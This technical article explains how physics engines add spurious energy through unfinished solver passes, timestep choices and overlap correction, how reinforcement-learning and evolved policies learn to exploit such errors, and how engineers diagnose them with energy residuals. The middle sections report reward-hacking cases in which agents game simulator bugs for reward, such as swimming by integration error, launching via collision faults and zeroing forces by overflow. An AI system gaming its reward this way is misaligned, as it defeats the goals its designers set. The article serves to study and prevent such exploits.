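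The remaining approach speed increases the overlap between the bodies, and energy is added later, when the engine's overlap correction converts that overlap into separation speed. In an engine that starts every step from zero and is set to remove a fifth of the overlap per step, the same stack comes to rest 11.7 millimetres deep in the floor. At that depth the correction's target speed for pushing the boxes out is 0.47 metres per second, but ten passes deliver only enough impulse to balance gravity. If a robot lifts the heavy box away, only one contact is left, and one pass solves it exactly. The light box then jumps up at the full 0.47 metres per second, with 0.11 joules of kinetic energy.

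The stack lost about 11.5 joules while it sank, a hundred times as much as the light box gained. An energy balance over the whole episode would therefore be negative, even though the residual is positive in the step when the box jumps.

The same thing can happen at joints. An impact opens a gap that the solver should have prevented, and the correction pulls the parts back together. A finished solution would stop them as the gap closes, but they can overshoot if the solver stops too early. This affects engines that treat each joint as a constraint between separate bodies. MuJoCo describes a robot by its joint angles, so ordinary joints cannot separate, and only closed loops and other added connections can drift.

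Some engines correct position errors and then run solver passes that ignore them. In PhysX, according to *Isaac Gym* (2021), "position iterations" correct velocity and position errors together, and "velocity iterations" correct only velocity errors. Rapier also runs passes without the overlap correction, to remove the energy that the correction added.

### Softness and sinking without an energy gain

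Many unfinished solutions never lead to a violent correction. *Non-Smooth Newton Methods for Deformable Multi-Body Dynamics* (2019) reports that Gauss-Seidel-type solvers converged very slowly at high mass ratios, and that the bodies of a heavy stack sank deep into one another. Position-based dynamics, a related method from computer graphics, moves bodies directly to satisfy the constraints. Its result depends on the timestep and the number of passes (*Simulation Methods for Multiphysics Phenomena in Visual Computing*, 2026), so the same material can look soft with few passes and stiff with many.

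Stopping early also makes friction inaccurate, because the friction limit is proportional to the normal force at the contact. In the first step of the example, ten solver passes starting from zero produce less than a tenth of the correct impulse between the boxes. A sideways push that friction should easily resist could then make the upper box slide.

Contacts can also stay soft after the solver has finished. MuJoCo makes its contacts slightly soft on purpose, which gives each step a single solution. Beker and colleagues explain that a pen held between two fingers in such a model slowly slips down no matter how hard the fingers press. MuJoCo can suppress this slip with extra passes that treat friction as rigid, but its developers warn that these passes can occasionally make models with many interacting contacts unstable.

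Stacks with heavy boxes on top show both kinds of failure. *CRISP* (2026), which presents a new simulator, tested stacks in which each block was 10 or 100 times as heavy as the one below, with one block dropped from slightly above the stack. Isaac Sim was stable at a ratio of 10, with slight bouncing, but became unstable at 100, probably because its contact solver was not accurate enough. MuJoCo oscillated, especially at 100, which the paper attributes to its intentionally soft contacts. The new simulator remained stable at both ratios. The comparison tracks the blocks' heights, so it doesn't establish how much energy Isaac Sim added.

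*Projective Affine Body Dynamics for Multibody Systems* (2026) reports a similar failure of sequential impulses, the form of projected Gauss-Seidel that Bullet uses. The simulation became unstable with a stack of six boxes, each ten times as heavy as the one below it. The top box weighed 100,000 times as much as the bottom one, a far more extreme ratio than most robot tasks involve.

### Temporal Gauss-Seidel, Newton and conjugate gradients

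PhysX also offers temporal Gauss-Seidel. After each of the N passes in a step, this solver provisionally moves every body for 1/N of the step's duration at the velocity it has just calculated. The next pass uses the updated position errors. According to *Isaac Gym*, this converges as well as N short steps with one pass each, and each pass takes almost the same amount of computation as a pass of ordinary Gauss-Seidel. The temporal solver still corrects one constraint at a time, so the effect of a heavy load has to spread through the stack from contact to contact.

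MuJoCo's default solver uses Newton's method, which adjusts all the accelerations together. In each pass, it calculates how the remaining error depends on every acceleration and solves one system of equations to find the best combined change. The weight of the heavy box can therefore affect the floor contact within a single pass. Beker and colleagues rate this method as robust at large mass ratios and say it needs only a few passes, though each pass takes more computation. The system has one equation for each independent direction of motion, regardless of the number of contacts, so it stays small when a robot touches many things at once. Gauss-Seidel used to be MuJoCo's default, but according to its current documentation, Newton's method "appears to be better in every way".

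MuJoCo's third option, the conjugate gradient method, also changes all accelerations together. Each pass moves them along one direction, chosen partly from the previous direction, without solving a full system of equations. In *Non-Smooth Newton Methods for Deformable Multi-Body Dynamics*, a conjugate gradient solver for linear equations sometimes increased the error before reducing it, so a fixed cap on passes could stop it while the error was still raised. MuJoCo's version searches each direction for the point where its own measure of error is lowest, so that measure should not increase, but a low cap can still leave the solver far from the solution.

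Another method, ADMM, alternates between solving for all forces together and enforcing the limits on each contact. In *On Solving the Dynamics of Constrained Rigid Multi-Body Systems with Kinematic Loops* (2025), it handled large mass ratios better than the other solvers tested, but with a limit of 10,000 passes it converged in most cases, not all. Even a robust solver can therefore need more passes for a difficult mass ratio than would be practical in training.

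### Substeps instead of more passes

With a fixed amount of computing time, an engine can make many passes over one long step or divide the step into substeps with fewer passes each. The two-box stack shows why the second choice can be better. Suppose that the solver corrects positions directly. Gravity adds gh² to the depth of a resting stack in each step, and n passes multiply the error by rⁿ, where r = M/(M + m). The stack rests at the depth d where these effects balance:

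d = rⁿ(d + gh²), or d = gh² rⁿ/(1 − rⁿ)

With a mass ratio of 100, a timestep of 5 milliseconds and ten solver passes, the error is 2.3 millimetres. Splitting the timestep into ten substeps of 0.5 milliseconds, with one pass each, reduces it to 0.25 millimetres. One pass corrects much less than ten, but gravity adds only a hundredth as much error in a substep as in the full timestep.

In *Small Steps in Physics Simulation*, Macklin, Storey and colleagues (2019) tested this trade-off with a position-based solver that makes one pass per substep. They hung a heavy weight from a chain of rigid bodies, with a mass ratio of 1,000.

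| Setting | Computing time per frame | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step, 100 passes | 4 ms | joints visibly separate |
| 1 step, 500 passes | 17 ms | chain still stretches |
| 100 substeps, 1 pass each | 6 ms | chain stiff and stable |

Substeps take somewhat more computation than the same number of passes, but far less than the 500 passes that still failed. The researchers limited this computation by detecting collisions only once per frame (one displayed image), with a safety margin for contacts that might arise between detections. In a second test, a heavy box crushed the stack of capsules beneath it with 100 passes, but stayed up with 100 substeps.

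They also tested a chain of 20 particles with a weight that raised the mass ratio to 100,000, and measured an error of 322.1 metres with 100 passes and 3.2 metres with 100 substeps. The links are one centimetre long, so even with substeps the chain stretched to many times its proper length.

A hanging cloth kept more of its energy and moved more freely with 40 substeps than with 40 passes, because this type of solver damps motion less when the step is short. Macklin and colleagues therefore recommend adding the desired damping to the model explicitly. A simulation of the same cloth using ordinary springs and 40 substeps of semi-implicit Euler quickly diverged, so short steps alone didn't make it stable.

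The method reduces velocity errors, such as those from damping forces, only in proportion to the timestep, whereas position errors shrink with its square. With very many substeps, the position changes become so small that 32-bit numbers can round them away. Short steps also make overlapping bodies separate faster, so Macklin and colleagues had to cap the separation speed.

In *JGS2* (2025), a solver that corrects a deformable body piece by piece failed to converge on a very stiff figure after 10,000 passes with a timestep of 10 milliseconds. It converged only with a much shorter timestep, and needed more than 440 passes per step. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Macklin and colleagues accept an unfinished solution in each substep and let the next one continue the correction. But it means a stable simulation with one pass per substep may still be inaccurate for very stiff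 bodies.

Short steps also require a lot of computation in large scenes. *CENIC* (Kurtz and Castro, 2025) points out that a single fast contact can force a short timestep on an entire simulated factory floor or home. It proposes varying the timestep automatically, so that the simulator takes short steps only when the motion requires them.

### Why more passes can't repair a false overlap

If collision detection reports an overlap that doesn't exist, more solver iterations only enforce the resulting push more accurately, as in the stress test by Zhou and colleagues, where extra iterations made the cans fly out faster.

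With fewer passes, the solver may apply only part of the excessive push from a false overlap, which can look like an improvement. It also weakens the real contacts, so heavy objects sink and grips slip. The false overlap remains, and the object can still be thrown as soon as the contacts around it become easier to solve.

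## How policies learn to trigger the errors

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The simulator computes a motion, a formula chosen by the researcher turns the motion into a reward, and the learning algorithm makes highly rewarded motor commands more likely, even if the reward resulted from numerical error.

### From a chance launch to a habit

In each round of training, many copies of the robot run through an episode, a stretch of simulated time that ends after a fixed number of steps or when the robot falls. At every control step the policy chooses its motor commands partly at random, because the algorithm can only learn about commands that some copy has tried. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode.

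After each round, the algorithm calculates an advantage, which measures how much better or worse things went than expected. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) gives the standard rule for the update that follows:

change in the policy ∝ average of Σ Aₜ ∇ log π(uₜ | oₜ)

Here uₜ is the command at control step t, oₜ is what the policy observed, and π is the probability it gave that command. The term ∇ log π is the adjustment to the policy that raises this probability fastest, and Aₜ is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the command more likely in that situation, and a negative one makes it less likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, builds on this rule.

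The learning rule contains no equations of motion and treats the simulator as a black box. It therefore works well with contacts, where forces change abruptly, and an abrupt launch does not prevent learning either.

Random commands readily expose instabilities. *Non-Smooth Newton Methods for Deformable Multi-Body Dynamics* recommends reinforcement learning as a test of a simulator's robustness because it produces many random forces, torques and constraint configurations. JJJK's humanoid in Bullet shot into the air while it was only making random movements. Long training also gives rare events many chances to occur. In the humanoid training run described earlier, which lasted 368.6 million control steps, an event with a one-in-ten-million chance per step would happen about 37 times.

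Suppose that a batch contains 4,096 episodes. In 20 of them a contact error launches the robot and the return is 1,000. The other 4,076 episodes earn 100 each. The mean return is 104.4, and the standard deviation, which measures the spread, is 62.7. Many programs normalise the advantages by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation:

launch: (1,000 − 104.4) / 62.7 = +14.3

ordinary episode: (100 − 104.4) / 62.7 = −0.07

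The 20 launches together carry as much weight in the update as all the other episodes combined.

This example gives every command in an episode the same advantage, so the update also reinforces harmless commands in episodes with a launch. Those harmless commands differ from one launch to the next, so their effects largely cancel out. The commands that caused the launches push the policy in the same direction each time.

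If there are just two possible returns, the advantage of a launch depends only on how rare launches are. It is √(4,076/20), or 14.3, whether a launch returns 1,000 or a million. Real returns also vary between ordinary episodes. If that variation has a standard deviation of 30, a launch that returns 1,000 still has an advantage of 12.9, but a numerical gain that raises the return from 100 to 110 has an advantage of only about 0.3, which is easily lost in ordinary variation if the gain occurs in just 20 episodes. A policy can still learn to use a small gain that occurs in most episodes and grows as the robot moves faster, just as it learns any slight improvement in its gait.

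Suppose a launch depends on a single command, which the policy draws from a normal distribution. The launch happens whenever the command is at least 2.58 standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of about 20 in 4,096. As the updates move the mean towards this threshold, launches become more common.

| Shift of the centre (standard deviations) | Launches in 4,096 episodes | Advantage of a launch | Advantage of an ordinary episode |
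|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | +14.3 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 232 | +4.1 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1,145 | +1.6 | −0.62 |
| 3 | 2,709 | +0.7 | −1.40 |

By the last row most episodes contain a launch, and the updates are making ordinary walking much less likely.

PPO limits how much a single update can change the policy. A common setting removes the incentive to raise a command's probability by more than 20% per batch, even if the command's advantage is +14. But these increases compound, and 25 updates at 20% each take a probability from 0.5% to nearly 50%. Twenty-five updates is not many. *Non-Smooth Newton Methods for Deformable Multi-Body Dynamics* reports that PPO learned to open a drawer in fewer than 100 training iterations.

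### What makes an error learnable

A policy can only learn to trigger an error that its commands influence. If launches happened regardless of the robot's commands, the launched episodes would contain the same mix of commands as other episodes, and the effects of their large advantages on the policy would cancel out, apart from noise.

A policy can influence these errors through the timing of contact. When a foot lands on a stiff floor, as in the earlier bounce example, a 2-millimetre change in its height can determine whether it loses energy or leaves with five times as much. A policy can also drive a joint against its limit, where the constraint solver has to stop it, or reverse a light limb so fast that the forces change substantially within a timestep.

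The error must also be repeatable, meaning that similar commands in similar situations have similar results. A launch that requires the robot to be within a hundredth of a millimetre of one position will seldom recur. But a policy can exploit some errors without precise timing. The bounces in the same example gain energy on average, so a policy could benefit just by hitting the floor more often.

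For a policy to learn to trigger the errors, the reward has to increase with what the added energy produces, usually speed, height or distance. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward of the Gymnasium Ant, a four-legged simulated robot that researchers often use to compare learning algorithms. The Ant is rewarded for moving forward and staying upright, and penalised for large motor commands. Numerical energy increases the reward for progress without adding to the motor penalty, so that penalty makes exploiting the errors more attractive relative to ordinary walking. An optional penalty on large contact forces could discourage violent ejections. The Ant weighs only 0.91 kilograms despite its half-metre-wide torso, so one joule of added energy is enough to lift it 11 centimetres.

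The same kind of error can hinder a policy when the reward is for something else. In the audit by Zhou and colleagues, cans flew out of baskets, which mostly turned successes into failures. Those benchmarks score each episode with a scripted check of the final state and do not examine the physics that led to it. A training program with such a check would also reward an object that was ejected and landed in the right place.

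### Errors that end the episode

The robot must also be able to collect the reward before the episode ends. Suppose the instability in the batch of 4,096 episodes crashes the simulation instead of launching the robot, and the 20 affected episodes earn 10 instead of 100. The advantages keep their size but change sign, to −14.3 for a crash and +0.07 for an ordinary episode. The update now makes the commands that led to the crash less likely.

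An error that brings extra reward can still lower the total if it ends the episode early. A robot that earns 1 point per control step collects 1,000 points in an episode of 1,000 steps. If an instability at step 200 adds a bonus of 50 points but triggers a reset, the robot earns only 250 points in that episode.

Automatic resets teach the policy to avoid violent instabilities, but it can still use milder ones. When crashes become rare late in training, a researcher may conclude that the simulation is stable, when the policy has only stopped making the movements that crash it.

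Resetting the simulation after an error doesn't stop a policy from learning to exploit the error if the policy has already received enough reward. A robot that walks at 1 metre per second for 20 seconds covers 20 metres. An exploding robot that moves at 1,000 metres per second covers the same distance in a single control step of 0.02 seconds. If the reward is for distance, it earns as much as the walker, even if the engine resets it immediately afterwards. If a task consists mainly of penalties, a shorter episode has a higher return, so the policy may learn to cause the crash because the reset ends the episode.

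Some crashes produce invalid numbers, which the policy cannot learn from. A single invalid return makes the mean of the whole batch invalid, and unless the program filters out that return, the next update ruins the policy.

### Sims's evolved swimmers and jumpers

The published evidence that learning systems exploit numerical error is mostly anecdotal. The main collection is *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, for which Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers on mailing lists for stories and selected 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. The accounts are first-hand, but they were chosen as the "greatest hits", so they can't be used to estimate how often such exploits occur. None of the cases below includes an energy balance or a comparison of otherwise identical training runs with and without the error.

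Many of the older cases involve evolutionary algorithms, which simulate a population of designs, keep those with the highest scores and copy them with random changes. Unlike PPO, these algorithms don't calculate which commands to make more likely, but they also work only from scores, so an error that raises the score spreads in a similar way.

In the early 1990s, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, along with the networks that controlled their joints. He warned in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit any energy leak in the simulation, and even round-off errors, which arise because computers store only a limited number of digits.

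Lehman and colleagues trace the warning to Sims's simulator, which first used a simple Euler method that worked well for typical motion. When Sims evolved creatures for swimming speed, some twitched small body parts, and the accumulated integration errors propelled them through the water at unrealistic speeds. This is consistent with explicit Euler, which adds energy faster at higher frequencies of motion, although Lehman and colleagues don't specify which form of Euler's method Sims used.

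Drag may have contributed. Sims's simulated water resisted each moving surface with a force proportional to its area and speed, so it acted as a damper. A part's damping coefficient b grows with its area, but its mass m grows with its volume, so small parts have the highest ratio of b to m and are the first to gain energy from explicitly computed damping. This is a guess, since Lehman and colleagues don't mention drag.

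Sims wrote the simulator and contributed to the collection, so the diagnosis of integration error is his own, though he gives no measurements. After he patched the exploits, the creatures found other ways to move. The simulator he described in 1994 used a fourth-order Runge-Kutta formula that estimated its own error and adjusted the timestep. That may have been the patch for the swimmers, but the collection doesn't give details.

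His jumping creatures exploited a different fault, an error in the collision code that threw them into the air when two of their body parts touched at the corners in a certain way. Sims patched this too. Lehman and colleagues call it a bug, so it may have been a programming mistake that a shorter timestep would not necessarily have fixed. On his web page *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims mentions a video of outtakes in which creatures found unexpected ways to cheat.

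### Soft robots that lengthened their own timestep

The best-explained case in the collection comes from Nick Cheney and colleagues, who evolved soft robots built from small cells. Their simulator set the timestep automatically to save computing time. It gave robots with more cells shorter timesteps, on the assumption that they were less stable.

Evolution shrank the robots to only a few cells, which lengthened the simulator's timestep. The robots' lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps, before the engine detected the collision. The engine pushed them out with an upward force, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

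Here the researchers could explain each step by which body size led to the added energy. They then increased the damping at ground contacts, raised the minimum size of the robots and adjusted the timestep calculation to reduce ground penetration. The account describes these changes together, so it's unclear which were necessary.

In another case from the collection, a numerical error hid a force instead of adding energy. In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design a controller for braking aircraft that land on a carrier. Almost immediately, it produced controllers with nearly perfect scores. They applied forces so large that the computer couldn't store the values, which sometimes rolled over to zero. The program then recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot. Feldt traced the loophole to the force calculation, but Lehman and colleagues don't say whether he repaired it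 and repeated the experiment.

### Creatures that exploded in a commercial engine

In 1999 and early 2000, Tim Taylor and Colm Massey rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs with a commercial physics engine called MathEngine. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* (Taylor and Massey, 2001) gives the usual timestep as 0.05 seconds, ten times the 5 milliseconds common in robot training today. At that timestep, semi-implicit Euler is stable only for springs that oscillate fewer than about six times per second. The paper doesn't name the engine's integration formula, so the actual limit may have differed. The creatures' joints had proportional-derivative controllers, and the engine used Baumgarte stabilisation to correct joints and contacts.

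Taylor and Massey limited the forces on the joints, but creatures still evolved forces and speeds too great for the timestep. The constraint solver failed to converge, the integrator produced wrong velocities, and the body parts flew off in random directions.

A trait that earned a high score by causing such an explosion could have spread quickly through the population. Each generation had 300 creatures. The researchers copied the best 60 unchanged into the next generation and filled the other 240 places mainly by drawing two creatures at random and letting the better one reproduce 90% of the time. The top creature would therefore survive and reproduce about 1.4 times per generation on average. If its offspring inherited the trait, the number of creatures with it could more than double each generation, and a typical run lasted 50 to 100 generations.

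Taylor and Massey prevented this by stopping the simulation of any creature that had exploded or triggered too many of the engine's numerical warnings. As a result, their paper documents that evolution produced movements the engine couldn't handle, but not that creatures gained from them. The warnings and the failed solver make a numerical cause very likely. This filter is the only remedy the paper describes using, and it removes affected creatures without correcting the error. They report no runs that compare timesteps.

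Both men worked for MathEngine's maker at the time, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults. They found a later version much more stable. But every engine they tried had weaknesses in some situations, and they thought evolutionary algorithms would almost inevitably encounter them.

### Flying robots in PyBullet

The clearest reports of reinforcement learning leading to flight come from a forum for PyBullet, the Python version of Bullet. In *The humanoid can fly in Pybullet* (2021), tingxfan reported that a humanoid trained with PPO eventually learned to fly. The training was curiosity-driven, meaning that it rewarded the policy for reaching unfamiliar situations. Flying could have earned this reward because being in mid-air was unfamiliar, even if the reward did not depend on height or speed.

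Two other forum users had similar trouble. One had a robot that flew into the air whenever it started to fall over, but didn't mention any learning. The other, francevezzi, was training a four-legged robot to jump, and it had learned to fly, apparently by using its motors to overcome gravity.

Erwin Coumans, the author of Bullet, replied that such behaviour could be caused by excessive forces or torques, too long a timestep, or the robot hitting its joint limits. He suggested smaller torques and a shorter timestep. Nobody reported whether either change worked, so numerical error is only a suspected cause.

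Excessive torque could make a robot jump very high without any numerical error, but it couldn't make one hover or keep climbing. Once a robot has left the ground, its motors have nothing to push against, so its centre of mass can only follow a parabola. If the PyBullet robots really stayed up, the simulation must have been creating upward momentum as well as energy. It isn't clear from the users' descriptions whether the robots stayed up or only jumped very high.

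The evidence is even weaker for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* shows a video of a HalfCheetah that the writer and his colleagues trained, and repeats a Twitter comment about AIs "breaking their simulations". The article doesn't identify a numerical cause or describe an attempted fix.

### Similar exploits with other causes

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a more recent collection by Dharna, Lu and colleagues, contains little evidence of energy added by numerical errors. It presents 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented, from the work of over 100 researchers. Six are grouped as cases of systems exploiting weaknesses in their environments, but the collection traces none of these to an integration formula or incompletely solved constraints.

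The closest example is a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI researchers built in MuJoCo. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, so that it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it. This was a constraint error, because the engine failed to keep two solid bodies apart. The hiders benefited from the ramp's disappearance, but nothing in the account suggests that they gained energy.

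The seekers learned to stand on a box and surf on it to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because the game let agents apply a force to themselves even when they were not touching the ground. That force was part of the model, so an energy balance would count it as work supplied from outside, and a more accurate integrator would not have stopped the surfing.

The same collection describes a humanoid that moved without using its feet. Walking simulations usually end an episode when the robot's torso drops below a set height. Batra and colleagues removed this rule while searching for varied gaits, and the humanoid fell over and propelled itself along the ground with its hips. Dharna and colleagues later group this case with exploited bugs in physics engines, but they mention no bug when describing it.

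Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy inside a neural network that imitated the video game Doom. The policy learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters' fireballs from forming, which doesn't work in the real game. As with numerical energy, training steered the policy toward states where the simulation was wrong and the score was high, but here the errors came from the network's predictions.

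A badly chosen score can also produce surprising movement, even when the physics is correct. When Sims first rewarded creatures for speed over the ground, they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Their energy came from their initial height. Some of Taylor and Massey's creatures started folded up and unfolded in one direction, which raised their score by moving their centre of mass without any real locomotion.

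Idealised motors are another common source of odd motion. According to Robohub's *Towards a virtual stuntman* (2018), characters trained with deep reinforcement learning often jitter and move their limbs too much. A simulated motor that can reverse its full torque instantly allows this jitter even with perfect integration, in which case the motor supplies all the energy. But a controller too stiff for the timestep also produces jitter, so the cause can't be identified from the motion's appearance alone.

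The remedy depends on the cause of the error. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes a team that was training a robot to throw a ball and wanted to prevent throws that would work only in simulation. The simulator didn't reproduce the complicated friction in the robot's gears, so the team trained a neural network to imitate the real motors. A shorter timestep would have reduced the integration error without correcting the motor model.

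## How to tell that a motion is powered by numerical error

A policy that has learned to trigger an error repeats it episode after episode, so an engineer can record the motion and study it one timestep at a time. The first clue is odd-looking movement. An energy balance can then show whether the simulation added energy, and controlled changes help narrow down where that energy came from.

### Visible signs

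| Sign | Numerical cause it suggests | Other explanations to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity jumps within one timestep | Correction of a deep or false overlap | A collision with something fast, or a motor without a torque limit |
| Vibration reverses at every timestep | A controller or damper too stiff for the timestep | A policy that reverses its own commands, though only once per control step |
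| Speed rises without motor work | Integration error in a spinning body or a chain of links | Gravity, a spring releasing energy, or a force the user added |
| A body never comes to rest | Contacts or a torque-limited controller repeatedly adding energy | Random commands from a policy still in training |
| Invalid numbers appear | Any of these errors, after it has grown out of control | An impossible mass or inertia, or a programming mistake |
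| Return rises suddenly in training | The policy has found an error that pays | A new skill, or a loophole in the reward |

A rough calculation often shows whether a velocity jump is suspicious. Gravity changes an object's velocity by only 0.05 metres per second in a 5-millisecond step. In a single collision, a moving body, however heavy, can give an object at rest no more than twice the moving body's speed. An object that leaves faster than that probably got its speed from overlap correction.

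Vibration is easy to miss in a log with one entry per control step. If a control step has four timesteps, a joint that reverses at every timestep is in the same phase each time the log samples it. The log then shows a constant nonzero velocity but an unchanging position. Video at 50 frames per second can miss the vibration for the same reason, so the recording has to include every timestep.

When the return rises suddenly, the engineer can compare the policies saved just before and just after the rise. If the later policy has a much larger energy residual, numerical error is a likely reason for its higher return.

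### Computing the energy residual

The residual is the energy gain that motor work, outside forces and modelled dissipation do not explain. Computing it requires the energy at exactly the start and end of each step. In MuJoCo, computing the forward dynamics again after the step updates the energy and other derived quantities.

*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) reports a mismatch of this kind in Reacher, a standard task with a two-jointed arm. Reacher's observations combine joint angles from the end of the step with a fingertip position from earlier in the step. The discrepancy was about 6 × 10⁻⁹, too small to affect training, and one extra forward computation reduced it to rounding error.

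Motor work also needs care. If a constant torque τ acts on a free joint for one step, the joint's kinetic energy changes by exactly

τ × h × ½(v₀ + v₁)

where v₀ and v₁ are the angular velocities before and after the step. A program that multiplies the torque by v₀ alone underestimates the work of an accelerating motor and reports a false gain of h²τ²/(2I). For a joint with an inertia of 0.01 kilogram square metres, a torque of 5 newton-metres and a timestep of 5 milliseconds, that is 0.031 joules per step.

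Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael measured how much this choice matters by estimating the damping of a motorised two-link pendulum from its energy balance, using three damping settings and five timesteps. Averaging the power at the two ends of each step recovered the damping to within 0.33% in 14 of the 15 cases. Using the power at the start of the step gave a clear result in only 2 cases, and the damping was wrong by up to 96%.

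Dissipation is the hardest term to compute, because friction and impacts turn energy into heat in ways that an engine may not report. The test still works without it, because real dissipation is never negative and leaving it out can only lower the residual. A large positive residual is therefore still evidence of added energy, but the test misses any gain smaller than the dissipation.

According to MuJoCo's *XML Reference*, the engine's energy output leaves out energy stored in constraints, which include soft contacts. The program therefore has to sum the residual from just before the bodies touch until just after they separate. For stiff motor controllers, it has to treat the controller as a spring and damper, as explained earlier.

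### Setting the threshold

Even a correct simulation has a nonzero residual. In free fall under semi-implicit Euler, v₁ = v₀ − gh and the height changes by hv₁. The energy therefore changes by

½m(v₁² − v₀²) + mghv₁ = −½mg²h²

For a body moving under gravity alone, a timestep h of 5 milliseconds gives an energy offset of about −0.0012 joules per kilogram in every step. When other forces also act on the body, the offset is ½mgh(v₁ − v₀), where v₀ and v₁ are the vertical velocities at the start and end of the step. The offset is negative while the body falls freely and positive while it accelerates upwards. Over a complete stride the vertical velocity returns to its starting value, so the offsets cancel.

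A practical check therefore needs two thresholds. One applies to single steps and catches ejections, which usually stand out. The 10-gram can that PhysX threw out of its basket gained 2.4 joules in one 4-millisecond step, about 300,000 times its free-fall offset.

The other threshold is for detecting slow gains and applies to the sum over a stride or a second. A 12-kilogram robot has a free-fall offset of −0.014 joules per step. A gain of 0.01 joules per step would be hard to see against this offset, but it adds up to 2 joules per second.

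Neither threshold has a standard value. One way to choose them is to record ordinary movements, such as standing and slow walking, and repeat them at a quarter of the timestep to confirm that they gain no energy. Each threshold can then be set to a few times the largest corresponding positive value in those recordings. Dividing the summed residual by the motor work over the same period also helps. If numerical error supplies 1% of the energy, the gait probably doesn't depend on it, but at 50% it almost certainly does.

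Where possible, the program should calculate a separate energy balance for each loose object, because energy losses elsewhere in the scene can hide the energy gained by an object that is launched, as in the earlier example of the sinking stack.

### Switching off motors, damping and contacts

The tests to isolate the cause start from a state saved shortly before the energy gain. According to MuJoCo's documentation, two simulations with the same saved "integration state" produce identical results. This state includes the solver's starting guess as well as the positions, velocities and commands. Before changing anything, the engineer replays the simulation from the saved state to check that the gain recurs.

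The first test is to turn off the motors and the damping, using the "actuation" and "damper" switches in MuJoCo. Without motors or outside forces, the robot can lose energy in contacts but can't gain any. If its energy still rises, the cause is in the integration formula, the contacts or the constraint solver. If the rise stops, the engineer turns the damping back on and then the motors. The likely cause is a damper too strong for the timestep if the rise returns with the damping, or a stiff controller if it returns with the motors.

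Damping can also add energy because of a mistake in the model. MuJoCo lets users define a damping force that varies with speed as av + bv|v| + cv³, but does not check that this force always opposes the motion. With coefficients of 1, −3 and 1, for example, it pushes a joint forwards at speeds between about 0.4 and 2.6 radians per second. A residual that uses this formula for dissipation would be close to zero, because the energy comes from the model.

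The second test simulates a single body without contacts or gravity, starting with the spin it had in the recording. Its kinetic energy should stay constant. If the energy rises, the engine is integrating the gyroscopic torque badly. If it stays constant, the engineer can repeat the test with the whole limb or robot. If the energy rises only in this repeat, the gain comes from the forces between the links or from the constraints that hold them together. If it rises in neither test, contacts are the likely cause.

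A test without contacts must also exclude contacts between parts of the same robot. In JJJK's thread about the humanoid that shot into the air, another user started the robot 200 metres up and reduced gravity to a tenth of normal. The robot's velocity still sometimes became very large, so he concluded that contact forces were not the cause, although he soon doubted the result. JJJK had enabled self-collision, and the other user mentioned no change to that setting, so the robot's limbs could still have collided with each other. Velocity was also a poor measure, because the robot would reach almost 20 metres per second in a fall from that height, even with the reduced gravity.

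### Repeating the motion with a shorter timestep

The next test replays the recorded commands at half and a quarter of the original timestep. Each command must act for the same simulated time, so a command that lasted 4 steps now lasts 8 or 16. If the robot has joint controllers, the recording should contain their target angles rather than their torques. Replaying the torques would repeat the controllers' errors from the original run instead of letting them compute new torques at the smaller timestep.

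| Energy gain over the same simulated time | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Halves with each halving of the timestep | Error of a first-order integration formula |
| Falls about 30-fold with each halving | Error of fourth-order Runge-Kutta (RK4) |
| Disappears abruptly below a certain timestep | A spring, damper or controller that was beyond its stability limit |
| Stays the same | A fault in the model |
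| Grows up to fourfold with each halving | Correction of an existing overlap by a fixed fraction per step |

The RK4 figure comes from Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael's simulations of Acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the joint between the links. With the motor off, reducing the timestep from 0.2 to 0.05 seconds lowered the relative energy error over 40 seconds from 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.9 × 10⁻⁷. The energy gain is less regular in bouncing contacts because it depends on when each impact falls within a timestep, so a trend appears only over many impacts.

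Gymnasium, the library that contains Acrobot, also offers a variant of it with a model fault that looks like an integration error. The variant's equations omit one of the velocity-dependent forces, and its energy drifted by about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ regardless of the timestep. If the researchers had tested only one timestep, they might have blamed the integrator.

Simulately's *Frequently Asked Questions*, part of a community guide to robot simulators, suggests an extreme version of the test that uses a timestep of 0.00001 seconds. At that timestep, one simulated second takes 100,000 steps, which is far too slow for training but practical for a single recording.

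A shorter timestep can also reduce the error from a constraint solver that stops before converging, because the solver makes more passes per simulated second. Improvement therefore doesn't prove that the integration formula caused the motion. The next test distinguishes integration error from solver error.

### Changing the solver, the integrator and the separation speed

The engineer restores the original timestep and raises the limit on solver iterations, for instance tenfold. If the energy gain disappears, the solver was stopping too early. If it grows, the solver is probably enforcing an excessive overlap correction more accurately. Raising the limit has no effect if the solver never reaches it. MuJoCo's solver also stops when its estimated improvement falls below a tolerance, 10⁻⁸ by default, so the tolerance may need to be lowered too.

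If raising the iteration limit reduces the motion, the effect of forces carried over from the previous step can be tested by restoring the original limit and turning off warm starting. If the motion decreases again, those forces may have contributed to it, but the decrease may also occur because a solver that starts from zero applies less of a harmful correction.

Rerunning a simulation with another integrator can show which forces the original one handled badly. In one example from MuJoCo's developers, an ellipsoid rolling down a slope quickly diverges with the Euler integrator but behaves well with implicit and implicitfast. This points to the gyroscopic torque of a single body, which both of those integrators treat implicitly. In another, a complicated pendulum diverges with Euler and implicitfast, loses energy with implicit, and conserves energy well with RK4. This points to the forces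 between linked bodies, which implicitfast still computes from the old velocities.

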